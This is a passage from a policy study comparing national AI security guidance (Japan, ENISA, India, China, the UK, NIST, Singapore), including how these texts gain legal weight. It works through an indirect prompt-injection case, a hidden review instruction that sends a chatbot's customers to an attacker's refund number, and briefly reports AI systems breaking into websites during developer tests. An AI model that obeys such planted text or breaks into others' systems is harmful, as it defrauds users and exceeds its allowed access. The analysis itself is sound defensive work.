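ENISA announced three tasks when the group started work: to advise on AI security in general, to help with a study of threats, and to support guidelines proportionate to the risk. The study came first; ENISA published it in December 2020, with two of its staff as editors.

ENISA and its group began by listing everything in an AI system that someone might need to protect, such as data, models, people and processes. They sorted these assets into six categories and examined how each could fail. They then classified the resulting threats and matched them to stages of a system's life, from defining its purpose to maintaining it. This was almost the reverse of the method used by the Japanese subcommittee, which began with a contractor's list of known attacks and gave most of its attention to two of them.

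A group that starts from assets is less likely to overlook a threat just because nobody has written about such an attack, but it produces a long catalogue with no indication of where to begin. ENISA covered mainly machine learning in general, excluded particular industries, and left the likelihood and impact of threats in specific applications to later studies. Like the Japanese experts, it therefore did not address what a company with a limited budget most needs to know, namely which threats to deal with first. ENISA had a better reason for this omission, since it had not singled out any threats as the main ones.

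The study also covers data protection, which may reflect the Italian official's presence. It explains that processing personal data without appropriate security is unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation. When an AI system handles personal data, an otherwise voluntary security measure may therefore be part of a legal duty.

ENISA described the group's role in different ways. In the study, it thanked the members for "feedback, insight and validation", which suggests that they reviewed a text written by its staff. In a footnote, it credited the work on assets and threats jointly to itself and the group, and in its press release it said that the group had also supported the drafting. Without minutes, outsiders cannot tell which description is most accurate. ENISA also thanked the Commission's justice department, its own standing Advisory Group and a network of national liaison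 officers for comments or other input. It did not mention a public consultation.

### What ENISA has published on AI since

ENISA followed its 2020 threat study with another on securing machine-learning algorithms. The European Commission then asked ENISA to identify existing EU and national good practices and requirements for AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI?* explains that the first two studies did not cover the whole life cycle of an AI system and the infrastructure around it. The 2020 study did go through the life cycle stage by stage, but it mapped threats and gave only high-level recommendations.

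ENISA responded in June 2023 with a framework for national authorities and companies. Digital Watch's *Key AI cybersecurity issues identified by ENISA* lists its three layers as basic cyber security, security specific to AI, and security specific to an industry. The agency released the framework with a series of reports that also dealt with threats and research needs, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks*. CyberSecurity Italia's *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* reported that in the same year the agency examined how well published standards covered AI security and where they had gaps.

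*On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the opinion of ENISA's Advisory Group, which is separate from its working group on AI. The advisers urged the agency to write a practical guide to securing AI systems. They also wanted a simple risk worksheet for small companies and standard contract clauses that would let a buyer verify a supplier's security. ENISA had asked its working group to support guidelines five years earlier, so the advisers evidently did not think the 2023 framework had met the need.

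The opinion does not bind ENISA. The advisers also argued that the agency needed the skills and strategy to work on AI security across all its activities, since one more publication would not solve the problem.

Since then, attention in Brussels has moved towards attackers who use AI. In July, ENISA (2026) published a note on how advanced models speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Unusually, the note includes a version history that records who saw each version, though not what anyone changed. It shows an internal draft on 4 May, then several weeks of comments from the network of national incident response teams and from EU-CyCLONe, the network of national officials who manage large cyber crises. The Management Board discussed the text in June. ENISA also credited industry, academics and open-source developers with useful insights, but the history lists no public consultation.

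The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 7 July, gives ENISA more work of this kind. Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* (2026) reports that, from the third quarter of 2026, the agency is to issue guidance on protection against AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in cyber defence. Such guidance would only partly help a company protect its own chatbot.

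ENISA still uses ad hoc groups for other subjects. Its *Call for Applications* (February 2026) sought experts on security architecture and managing vulnerabilities. The agency could therefore use the rule that created the AI group again if it decides to write the guide its advisers asked for.

### India's broad remit

India asked its experts to consider the governance of AI as a whole. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up an advisory group under Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, to develop a regulatory framework suited to the country. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras, led its subcommittee on governance and guidelines. USISPF (2025), a US-India business forum, dates the advisory group to 9 November 2023, and Mondaq (2025) gives the same date for the subcommittee, so the ministry may have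 created both that day.

India's arrangement resembles Japan's, with a small group working under a larger one, but it addressed a very different question. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, describes a study of gaps in existing rules and a proposal for making AI systems trustworthy and accountable. According to Lexplosion's *MeitY invites public comments on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the study covered four subjects: cyber security, deepfakes and other malicious content, intellectual property, and bias. On security, the experts mainly asked whether Indian law and institutions could cope. An engineer would need more specific guidance to defend a system against prompt injection.

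Their main proposal, according to Storyboard18, was a permanent committee to coordinate the ministries and other authorities that deal with AI. Such a committee could eventually help security by stopping departments from issuing conflicting advice. Japan handled that problem by inviting other ministries to observe.

The ministry published the subcommittee's report on 6 January 2025, about 14 months after creating the group, and at first gave the public three weeks to comment. Several organisations outside industry responded. The Centre for Internet & Society (2025), an Indian research organisation, welcomed the report and hoped for more chances to comment. The Internet Governance Project (2025) objected to the term "AI", preferring "advanced machine learning", and pointed out that such applications had existed for 30 years. Its comments are dated 24 February, four weeks after the first deadline,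 so the ministry seems to have accepted submissions for longer than it had announced.

In July 2025 a new drafting committee took over, again under Ravindran. Its guidelines came out on 5 November, and LexisNexis (2025) described them as a "significantly changed revision" of the January text, with a hands-off approach to regulation. IBTimes India's *MeitY launches India's AI Governance Guidance with 'Do No Harm' principle* lists their contents as seven principles, recommendations on six areas of governance, a plan of action, and practical guidelines for industry, developers and regulators. S. Krishnan said at the launch that the government would use existing legislation wherever possible.

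Security was therefore only one of many concerns. One foreword to the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) calls the concentration of computing power, data and models in a few global companies a critical challenge. A government with that priority has reason to focus its experts on access to AI, but a company looking for technical defences will find such a text less useful than the Japanese one.

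In India, experts considered how to govern AI, while CERT-In, the national incident response team, issues technical security advice separately. In July 2025, for example, it issued guidelines on bills of materials, which are lists of the components in a product, and extended them to AI systems. Such a list helps a company find out whether it uses a model or dataset that someone has tampered with.

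The change of committee also reduced the value of the consultation. People commented on a report that the second committee then rewrote, and the ministry seems to have held no further consultation before publishing the new version. Abhishek Singh, another official at the launch, emphasised that the committee had consulted the public. This was true of the first text, and the comments may well have led to some of the changes. But anyone who disagreed with a new passage could not object before it became official, whereas people in Japan saw the actual wording before it was final.

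### China's standing committee

China used an existing group, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which belongs to the Standardization Administration of China and writes standards for the whole field. Its specialist working groups cover areas such as cryptography and security evaluation. Chinese national standards normally list the organisations and people who drafted them, but not who argued for a particular requirement.

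The committee's requirements for generative AI services went through two rounds of drafting.

| Date | Text |
|---|---|
| 11 October 2023 | First draft of a technical document, for comment |
| 29 February 2024 | Final technical document, TC260-003 |
| 17 May 2024 | Draft national standard, for comment |
| 25 April 2025 | Final national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 |
| 1 November 2025 | Standard takes effect |

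TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) became a finished technical document in less than five months. The full standard followed almost 14 months later, in April 2025, and took effect that November. Publishing the lighter document first gave companies and officials something to use in the meantime, as the Code of Practice did in Britain.

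TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) added a clause on supply chain security for a model's hardware and software, and the committee based the national standard on that document. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the successive versions, so foreign readers can compare them. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) notes that the final version added much more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. Readers cannot tell from the comparison whether a change came from a public comment, a company on the committee or a government department.

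The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security". The committee chose "security" for the English title of its draft standard. CSET explains in its translator's note to *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* that it mostly preferred "safety" because the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate attack. Much of the text therefore falls outside the Japanese ministry's definition of AI security.

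### How a committee's text gains force

A standards committee cannot punish a company, but its text gains force when a law sets a general requirement and the regulator needs a way to decide whether a company has met it.

In China, that law is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, TC260's 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* supports the measures by setting a clear standard for this assessment. The committee evidently intended this use, since the section on scope offers the document both to providers, for their own assessments, and to the responsible government department, as a reference for judging them.

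Article 17 requires a company launching a chatbot to assess the service but does not set a limit for bad training data. Under the committee's first draft, the company would have to blacklist any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content was illegal or inappropriate, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. For example, if the company checked 1,000 posts from an online forum and found 60 such posts, or 6 per cent, it would have to give up the forum as a source.

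The company might have a good argument for another method, such as removing the 60 posts and others like them, but it would have to persuade an official whose own reference document contains the 5 per cent rule. Most companies would find it easier to follow the document, even though it is not a law. The letters GB/T mark the later national standard as recommended, but it too becomes difficult to ignore once the regulator measures companies against it.

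Participation in the committee is therefore more valuable than it looks, because someone who gets a number changed in a technical document may in practice change what the law requires. Japan's ministry has attached no such assessment to its guidelines, so a company that failed to influence them could still choose different measures.

The regulator relies on the text, but companies may not follow it. CSET questions how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the national standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. An assessment before launch covers the service only as it is then, and the company may have replaced the model a few months later.

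The European Union is preparing a similar link between a standard and a law through a more formal process. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting a standard on cyber security for AI systems, intended to support the AI Act. According to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft went out for national comments on 7 May 2026, and publication is due in January 2027. If the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that companies that follow it meet the legal requirements it covers. European companies would therefore know from the law what they gain by following the standard, while Chinese companies have to infer this from how officials use the Chinese committee's text.

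## How the guidance itself compares across countries

AI security guidance differs between countries in its intended readers, the kinds of AI it covers and its level of detail. The table compares the latest versions of six texts.

| Text | Addressee | AI covered | Organising principle | Main threats | Technical detail | Wording of duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's guidelines, March 2026 | AI developers and providers | Systems with LLMs; image classifiers in an annex; no agents | Threat | Prompt injection, denial of service | High, with sample rules | Examples to choose from; ordinary precautions are "necessary" |
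| Joint guidelines, November 2023 | Providers of AI systems | All machine learning | Life cycle, four stages | Attacks on models and data, supply chain | Medium | Descriptions of good practice |
| UK Code of Practice, January 2025 | Developers, system operators, data custodians | All AI (narrower in the ETSI standard) | Life cycle, 13 principles | Data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, model inversion | Medium, with a separate implementation guide | "Shall", "should" and "can" |
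| NIST's Cyber AI Profile, draft of December 2025 | Any organisation that builds, buys or faces AI | All AI, without a definition | Management function | Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI | Low, with references to other texts | Voluntary outcomes, ranked 1 to 3 |
| Singapore's guidelines, October 2024 | System owners | AI systems in general | Life cycle, five stages | Supply chain attacks, attacks on models | Low, with measures in a companion guide | Voluntary principles |
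| China's national standard, April 2025 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Generative AI services | What an assessor inspects: data, model, service | Unlawful or harmful output, bad training data | High for data and testing | Requirements in a "recommended" standard |

The American text is the least finished. In November 2026, NIST's project page for the *Cyber SI Profile* still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments", although NIST had held three more working sessions in April and May. The draft had received more than 1,400 comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changed the names of NIST's projects but not the documents NIST had already issued, so readers may find the same profile under either name.

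Governments usually spread their advice over several documents, so comparing single texts understates what each country offers. The Japanese ministry lists four companions to its guidelines, on AI in business, evaluation, red teaming and government purchasing. Singapore and the United Kingdom put practical detail in separate guides. NIST plans five sets of detailed controls, including one for LLM assistants and two for agents. By October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI. An American company with a chatbot therefore still has no official equivalent of the Japanese annex.

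### Differences that matter in practice

The Japanese text is the easiest for an engineer to turn into settings, because the ministry's annex has sample rules for a system prompt and sample criteria for a filter. The joint British and American guidelines advise providers to check inputs and restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, but include no sample wording. However, their advice applies to many more systems, such as a bank's fraud detector or a face-recognition gate, and also to AI agents.

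The life-cycle texts also cover what to do when a defence fails. The joint guidelines advise providers to prepare incident procedures, and the UK Code requires plans for both incidents and recovery. Two of the six functions in NIST's framework, "respond" and "recover", cover this stage. The Japanese ministry calls audit logs necessary but doesn't explain what to do after a successful attack, such as when to switch the chatbot off or whom to inform. This omission is odd because the ministry accepts that no set of measures removes the threat completely.

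NIST is the only one of these bodies to rank its advice systematically. Megas and colleagues give each of 106 outcomes a separate priority for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and withstanding attacks that use AI. A 1 means high priority, a 2 moderate and a 3 "foundational", which they stress does not mean low. Understanding legal duties, for example, gets a 3 for securing AI systems but a 1 for using AI in defence, where AI can summarise the rules and spot breaches. Setting the organisation's tolerance for risk gets a 2 for securing AI systems and a 1 for withstanding attacks, because new kinds of attack may require a new judgement about acceptable risk.

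A company with a small budget needs a ranking like this, and neither the Japanese nor the British officials provide one. However, Megas and colleagues call their ranking subjective and don't always justify it. They promise a reason for every high or moderate priority, but for one moderate entry, on understanding what stakeholders expect when attackers use AI, they write only that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

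The profile also asks companies to consider two matters outside the Japanese definition of AI security. The first is using AI for defence, for example to sort through a security team's alerts. The second is attacks that use AI, which means a company has to prepare its staff for convincing fake emails, voices and videos. These concerns affect even companies that do not run any AI themselves, so NIST addresses the profile to almost everyone.

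China's standard differs most from the others because it controls content. The standards committee lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination and the violation of other people's rights. The committee also set pass marks in its 2024 technical document, from which it developed the standard. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

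The other five texts set no pass marks for refusals. Pass marks make an assessment easier to check, but these two measure only how a model responds to testers' questions, so a chatbot could meet both and still follow a command hidden on a web page.

### What "provider" means in each text

Suppose one company runs a chatbot and another made the model inside it. The texts give these two companies different names.

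| Text | Company that runs the chatbot | Company that made the model |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI provider | AI developer |
| Joint guidelines | Provider | Provider of a component |
| UK Code | System operator, and developer too if it builds or adapts the system | Developer |
| NIST draft | Organisation that uses AI | Supplier |
| Singapore | System owner | Supplier |
| China | Service provider | Service provider too, if it offers its own model to the public |

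The guidance documents use the word "provider" differently. In the simplest case in the joint guidelines, there is only a provider and a user, and the provider does everything from preparing the data to maintaining the finished system. A Japanese "AI provider" that followed this description would think it had to check training data it has never seen. In NIST's framework, an "external service provider" is an outside company whose work an organisation has to monitor, so "provider" can mean the organisation's supplier rather than the organisation itself.

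A model maker could also misread the Japanese text. Most of its main measures are for providers, so a company that thinks of itself only as a developer might skip them, even if it runs a public chatbot on its own model. A contract that requires "the provider" to follow official guidance should therefore specify which document applies and describe what the provider does.

### One chatbot under four texts

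The Japanese ministry's second worked example is a public chatbot that uses a bought-in model and fetches public information from the internet. A furniture shop's website chatbot would resemble this example if it ran on an LLM from another company and read manufacturers' and couriers' web pages to answer questions about products and deliveries.

The table lists the main things the shop would have to do under four of the texts. The Chinese column applies only if the shop offers the chatbot to the public in China, and some of the column's entries come from the committee's 2024 document.

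| Subject | Japan | UK Code | NIST draft | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-in model | Check its maker's disclosures, and perhaps test it | Check the supplier; justify the use of a badly documented model | Check suppliers before signing a contract | Use a model that the authorities have on file |
| Hostile input | Inspect prompts and web pages; label web text as outside data | Check inputs; assess the risk of outside connections | Protect the system from hostile input | Watch for injection attacks |
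| Access rights | Minimum necessary | Minimum necessary | Minimum necessary | Not specified |
| Testing | Red teaming | Security tests before launch | Security tests and exercises | Assessment with pass marks |
| Monitoring | Audit logs, limits on requests | Logs of system and user actions | Continuous monitoring | Continuous monitoring of inputs |
| Change of model | Consider a review | Treat a major update as a new version | Assess the risk of the change | Repeat the assessment after an important update |
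| Users | No advice on informing them | Explain use, limits and handling of data | Explain intended use and known limits | Publish the service's limits |
| After an attack | No plan | Incident and recovery plans | Plans for response and recovery | Backups and recovery |

All four texts cover the choice of model, hostile input, testing, monitoring and changes to the system. A shop that wanted one programme for several countries could start with these five subjects. Most of the advice on them would also suit an online shop without a chatbot.

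Some requests appear in only one text. Japan's ministry supplies sample wording for labelling web pages as less trustworthy than the customer's question. British officials ask for a written justification if the shop chooses a poorly documented model. NIST wants the shop to prepare for AI-made phishing emails and consider using AI in its defence. China's committee requires a model known to the authorities, as well as tests for political content.

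Only the Japanese text omits advice on informing users, because officials considered it out of place in guidelines for developers and providers. The British, American and Chinese texts are also for companies, but all three cover what those companies should tell their users.

Suppose an attacker posts a review on a manufacturer's page with a hidden instruction. It tells any AI that reads the page to give customers a certain phone number for refunds. The number belongs to the attacker, who asks callers for their card details.

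Checking the supplier does not prevent this, because the model may come from an excellent company. Limiting access rights doesn't help, since the chatbot is allowed to read public pages and answer customers. Testers would find the weakness only if they planted a similar page. Logs would help the shop work out which customers saw the number, but only after someone complained.

The Japanese measures come closest to preventing the attack. A filter could detect the hidden line, or the label on the web text could lead the model to ignore it, but both depend on a model or a list of forbidden phrases detecting the attack. The annex's examples of output checks would probably miss the telephone number, because they look for leaked secrets and the number isn't one. The shop could add a small program that removes any telephone number not on its own list. This would work however the attacker worded the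 review, but it would not catch a false statement about the refund policy.

### Process, remit and date

Timing explains only some of these differences. NIST released its draft on 16 December 2025, nine days before the Japanese subcommittee finished its report. The two groups could read the same research and news, but they wrote for different readers, covered different systems and threats, and chose different levels of detail.

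The guidance differs largely because the bodies had different remits. Japan's cabinet had ordered a guideline on generative AI, and the subcommittee's terms of reference covered only technical measures. NIST set out to apply an existing security management framework, so its draft follows the framework's six functions and contains little on how to write a system prompt. China's committee wrote requirements that regulators could use under a law on generative AI services, which explains its attention to content.

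The joint guidelines, the UK Code and Singapore's guidelines came from different processes, but all three follow the life cycle of a system and cover many of the same subjects, including supply chains, assets and incidents. Agencies wrote the joint guidelines, the British government held an open call for views, and Singapore's cyber-security agency consulted on its own draft. The texts are probably similar because officials in London and Singapore both started from the joint guidelines. Judging from this rough comparison, the text they started from seems to have influenced the contents more than the way they consulted people.

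The process had more effect on particular passages. The call for views led the British government to add a principle on the end of a system's life to its Code, although Singapore's agency also covered that stage. In Japan, officials working alone might have left out the sample system prompts that practitioners wanted. But the subcommittee's terms of reference kept its members from adding much about consumers.

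Comparing these six texts cannot properly separate the causes, because each text had a different remit. A better test would be to give an appointed group and an open drafting project the same question at the same time. On the available evidence, a government that wants different guidance should probably try changing the question it asks before replacing the committee.

The publication date matters most for new technology. The 2023 joint guidelines mention prompt injection as one attack among several, while the Japanese experts made it their main subject two years later. Coverage of agents is changing in a similar way. Japan's ministry excluded them in March 2026, and in November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that concentrates on agents, with comments open until 18 December. Even for agents, the date explains only part of the difference, since Singapore had published draft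 advice on them before the Japanese subcommittee finished its work.

### Does AI need guidance of its own?

Many of the measures in these texts are older than LLMs. Security staff have long checked suppliers, limited access, kept logs and planned for incidents. NIST says its general catalogue of security controls can be used to manage risk to AI systems in ways similar to those for any software. Organisations can modify the controls for unusual risks. If that is right, a company may gain more from applying its existing rules to a chatbot than from studying a new document.

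Two American industry groups want guidance specific to AI but prefer that it build on existing practice. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*, they support the new profile because it builds on a framework that many organisations already use. A company that has arranged its security around that framework can add AI to its existing plans.

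Recent failures at AI companies also support the case for ordinary security practice. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, discusses AI systems that broke into other organisations' websites while being tested by their developers. The victims included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI research, and the website of Australia's healthcare system. McKinney and Python argue that basic precautions would probably have prevented the breaches, and that poor monitoring delayed the discovery of most of them.

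Those incidents are good evidence that even companies building the most advanced models neglect basic security. They are weaker evidence about how to protect a chatbot, because the AI systems were the attackers, and confining a model during a test is a different task from stopping an untrusted web page from misleading it.

NIST's draft can support either side, depending on how one counts. For four of the first eight outcomes in its governance table, Megas and colleagues write that standard practices are enough to secure AI systems. But they add general notes about AI to three of those four, such as a suggestion to include AI in the company's overall risk management. Only one of the eight, on understanding the organisation's mission, has no advice specific to AI. These outcomes are management tasks, where one would expect AI to make the least difference.

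The main argument for separate guidance is that LLMs do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. For this reason, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that anyone would ever fully fix prompt injection. Megas and colleagues argue that some weaknesses of AI systems in general are inherent in the model or its training data, and so hard to repair. Guidance on these weaknesses has to do more than recommend installing the latest update.

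In the furniture shop example, a security manager who knew only ordinary practice would treat the manufacturer's page as harmless because it contains no malware or requests for access, and would have no reason to restrict the telephone numbers in the chatbot's answers. Once the manager knows that the model may follow instructions on the page, the remedy is a conventional check that any programmer could write.

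Ordinary security practice therefore covers much of the work, but a company needs guidance on LLMs to know where to apply it. That guidance could be fairly short if it supplemented an existing security framework, as NIST's does. It would need more detail on the few measures without an older equivalent, such as labelling outside text and training a model to rank its instructions.

A supplement is useful only to a company that already has a security programme. Megas and colleagues assume that their readers have one, and the Japanese ministry covers ordinary precautions in about a page. The furniture shop may have neither a security team nor a programme, but it can still put a chatbot on its website in an afternoon. For a business of that size, a government would do better to publish one short document covering both ordinary precautions and those for LLMs.

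## After publication: legal weight, use and revision

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) attached no penalties to its guidelines, so their effect depends on how others use them. Government buyers can write them into tenders, customers can include them in contracts, and judges can consult them after a leak. A standards body or legislature can also turn the advice into a standard or a law.

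### Tenders and contracts

In a table in its guidelines, the ministry suggests that government staff buying generative AI can consult the guidelines alongside the Digital Agency's purchasing guideline. The agency also planned requirements based on the subcommittee's discussions, but a supplier doesn't have to take a measure until a government office includes it in a tender.

The lawyer Shibano (柴野, 2026), in *AI利活用におけるセキュリティ対策と法的責任*, describes three cases about leaks, one of which shows that the wording of a tender matters a great deal in court. A Japanese city had hired a company to design and build a data centre for its schools' network. In March 2018 intruders went through a public server to reach files on another server that held a lot of personal information. The city sued the company for about ¥177 million.

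The company had delivered firewalls that let all traffic from the public servers through to the internal network. It argued that the contract did not explicitly require it to configure them properly. In February 2023 the Maebashi District Court disagreed, because the city's request for proposals, the company's proposal and the later design documents all described firewalls that would restrict traffic.

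The court also rejected the city's claim that the company had a specific duty under the request for proposals, which had asked bidders to suggest suitable measures against foreseeable risks. Nor did the judges think the company had created such a duty by advertising its certification under ISO 27001, an information-security standard. A city buying a chatbot would therefore do better to specify read-only access to its database than to ask the supplier to "follow the ministry's guidelines", especially because the ministry lets each company choose among its examples.

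A customer also cannot rely on a standard that it never mentioned. In October 2020 the Tokyo District Court dismissed an online shop's ¥78 million claim against the company that had built its website. As part of a job worth ¥40,000 before tax, the company had installed another firm's payment software, which stored customers' card details in a log. The court found that the shop itself was supposed to meet the card industry's security standard and had never told the company to build the site to that standard. A customer who wants the ministry's measures in an AI system should likewise put them in the contract.

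### What a court may treat as reasonable care

Judges can also use official advice to fill a gap in a contract. In January 2014 the Tokyo District Court partly upheld a company's ¥109 million claim against the developer of its ordering system, after customers' card details leaked through SQL injection. The court found that the parties had implicitly agreed that the developer would protect the system to the technical standard of February 2009, when the company commissioned it.

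The judges used two official documents to work out that standard. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had warned companies about SQL injection in February 2006. In April 2007 the Information-technology Promotion Agency had named two programming methods for preventing it and described such protection as necessary. The developer had used neither method in parts of the program, so it had breached the contract.

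In the 2014 Tokyo case, the developer wrote the faulty program itself, and the weakness was well known. In the 2020 Tokyo case, the flaw was in someone else's software and had not been made public before the company handed over the site. A company that builds a chatbot on a bought-in model is like the 2020 company in that it did not make the model. But now that the ministry has published its guidelines, it can hardly claim that prompt injection took it by surprise.

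Shibano explains that negligence depends on whether a company could have foreseen and avoided the harm, which varies with the circumstances. With an LLM, avoiding the harm is the difficult part, because prompt injection has no complete remedy like the two programming methods. A court will more easily blame a company for omitting audit logs or request limits, which the ministry calls necessary, than for choosing one filter over another.

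The general AI Guidelines for Business make this use of the text more likely. In them, MIC and METI tell companies to take measures that are reasonable by the technical standard of the time, which is very close to the test in the 2014 case. Kitahama's *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) dates version 1.2 to 31 March 2026, four days after the security guidelines. The ministries' plan for that version, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (MIC and METI, 2026), added references to the security guidelines in the passages on security for all companies, for developers and for providers. A judge deciding what was reasonable for a chatbot can therefore follow the general guidelines to the security guidelines, which list the measures.

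No court seems to have done so yet, and it may take a while. The 2014 ruling came almost five years after the system was ordered, and the Maebashi ruling almost five years after the break-in.

Advice gains a more formal status when it becomes part of a standard or a law. Britain's Code of Practice became a European standard within a year, so a customer can now cite it by number in a contract. In China, regulators can use a committee's technical document to judge the security assessments that the law requires. Japan's security guidelines have so far been incorporated only into another set of guidelines.

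### The trade-secret argument

The subcommittee also offered companies a legal benefit. Under Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act, the owner of a trade secret can take action against people who wrongly obtain or use it. The owner has to show that it managed the information as a secret and that the information is useful and not publicly known. After a leak through a chatbot, the person who took the data could argue that the company had secured the system so carelessly that it was not managing the data as a secret.

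The members answered that argument in advance in their final report, and the ministry kept the passage. They believed that leaked data could still meet the secrecy condition if the AI system had the recommended measures and properly managed the data the company wanted to protect. The other two conditions would still apply.

Suppose a paint maker keeps a formula in the document store of its internal chatbot, and a departing employee uses prompt injection to copy it. If the chatbot had the recommended measures and only the company's chemists could read the file, the company would have a good argument that it kept the formula secret. If all the staff could open the file, the chatbot's filters would help that argument much less. If the formula was already widely known, the company would probably lose protection however well it had managed the file.

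The passage mainly benefits companies that use an AI system, because the secrets are often theirs but the developer and provider take most of the measures. A customer with valuable data therefore has a reason to ask for evidence of those measures before signing a contract. The passage does not protect a provider from a claim by a customer whose data has leaked.

It is also only the ministry's view of how the Act would apply, and a court could disagree. Readers can easily miss the conditions. Mynavi News's *AIの安全性確保へ指針案 事業者に情報漏えい対策要請* (2026), for example, reported that companies that took the measures would find it easier to get legal protection, but mentioned none of the conditions.

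### What is known about uptake

In a survey cited by @IT's *7割が“知っているだけ”の総務省AIセキュリティガイドライン “放置リスク”を避ける第一歩とは？*, about 70 per cent of the respondents who understood the Japanese guidelines had not yet fully incorporated them into their company's security. This is the only available figure on the guidelines' use, and the article does not name the survey.

That is weak evidence, because the article promotes an e-book on the subject and does not give the number of respondents or the sampling method. The headline also overstates the result by describing the 70 per cent as people who "only know" the guidelines, although some may have taken several of the measures.

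However, the figure excludes respondents who did not understand the guidelines. If 40 per cent of all respondents understood them (an invented number), the 30 per cent of that group who had fully applied them would be only 12 per cent of the sample.

The ministry has no register of companies that follow the text, because it did not create a certificate or ask companies to report what they do. There also seems to be no count of tenders or contracts that mention the text, and no comparable survey on the British, American or Singaporean texts to show whether 30 per cent is low. Without such measurements, nobody can tell whether companies use guidance from an expert subcommittee more than guidance from an agency's own staff.

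Officials saw that companies needed help with the longer AI Guidelines for Business. MIC and METI surveyed businesses on how much they used the guidelines, and some advisers worried that the growing text would put off local governments and small firms. METI prepared a short manual for beginners, and MIC a rule-based chatbot that helps readers find the relevant passage.

### Agents in Japan after December 2025

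The subcommittee left AI agents out of the guidelines, expecting the ministry to add supplements later, perhaps after a review by subcommittee members. Officials kept the plan for supplements but dropped the review. The cabinet has ordered them to update the guidelines by 31 March 2027.

There is no public sign that the subcommittee met in 2026. The latest minutes are from its sixth meeting, on 5 December 2025. The subcommittee may have met without publishing anything, since its chair can withhold minutes. No supplement on agents seems to have appeared by the end of October 2026.

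Work on agents went ahead elsewhere in the government. On 2 December 2025, three days before the subcommittee's last meeting, officials asked another MIC panel to discuss agents' uses, risks and safeguards. The officials' paper, *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (MIC, 2025), was prepared for the update of the AI Guidelines for Business.

METI's panel on the same guidelines was divided in February, according to its minutes, *第八回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (METI, 2026). One suggestion was to advise companies to run agents in an isolated environment with minimal access rights. A more cautious suggestion was to mention agents but leave their definition and specific risks to later years.

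The ministries chose a middle course for version 1.2, which defines an AI agent as a system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. They warned that agents offer attackers more ways in, are harder to control and might send internal data to outside systems. They advised providers to limit an agent's tools and access rights and to have a person make some of the decisions. They also advised users to check regularly what the agent has done.

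Developers received a warning that auditors who rely on an agent's own account of a decision could miss the real cause of a mistake. When an LLM gives reasons for a decision, it produces a plausible explanation that may not describe how it reached the decision.

The ministries gave "agentic AI", by which they mean systems of several agents working together, only a footnote and a brief warning that it may amplify risks. They planned to add a definition and specific risks in later years.

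MIC was responsible for two texts, published four days apart, that treated agents differently. The security guidelines excluded agents, while version 1.2 listed agent-related threats and defences. The two positions are partly compatible, since general advice to limit access rights requires less certainty than instructions for an engineer. But version 1.2 shows that officials could have included some advice on agents in the security guidelines too.

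The two MIC texts even define "agent" differently. The glossary of the security guidelines uses OWASP's definition, under which an agent also reasons about its environment and makes decisions. A company's simple automated tool might therefore count as an agent under one text but not the other.

日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) reported that MIC's panel began work on the next version of the guidelines on 30 October, for publication in March 2027. Officials proposed reorganising the measures for agents and robots by who must take them. These measures include minimal access rights and ways to stop a system that behaves abnormally.

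Almost fourteen months earlier, Hideyuki Tokuda had asked the parent task force about attacks that prevent people from stopping an AI system. The subcommittee's guidelines do not cover the question. Version 1.1 of the AI Guidelines for Business already listed an emergency stop among the steps users can take after a security breach.

### How long other governments took

Yu Arai of NTT Data Group warned the subcommittee about the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 18 September 2025. The table measures how long after that date each government published advice on agents.

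| Text | Method | Date | Scope | Months after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's draft addendum | Agency draft with public consultation | 22 October 2025 | Securing AI agents | 1 |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business 1.2 | Two ministries with expert panels | 31 March 2026 | General risks and precautions, for developers, providers and users | 6 |
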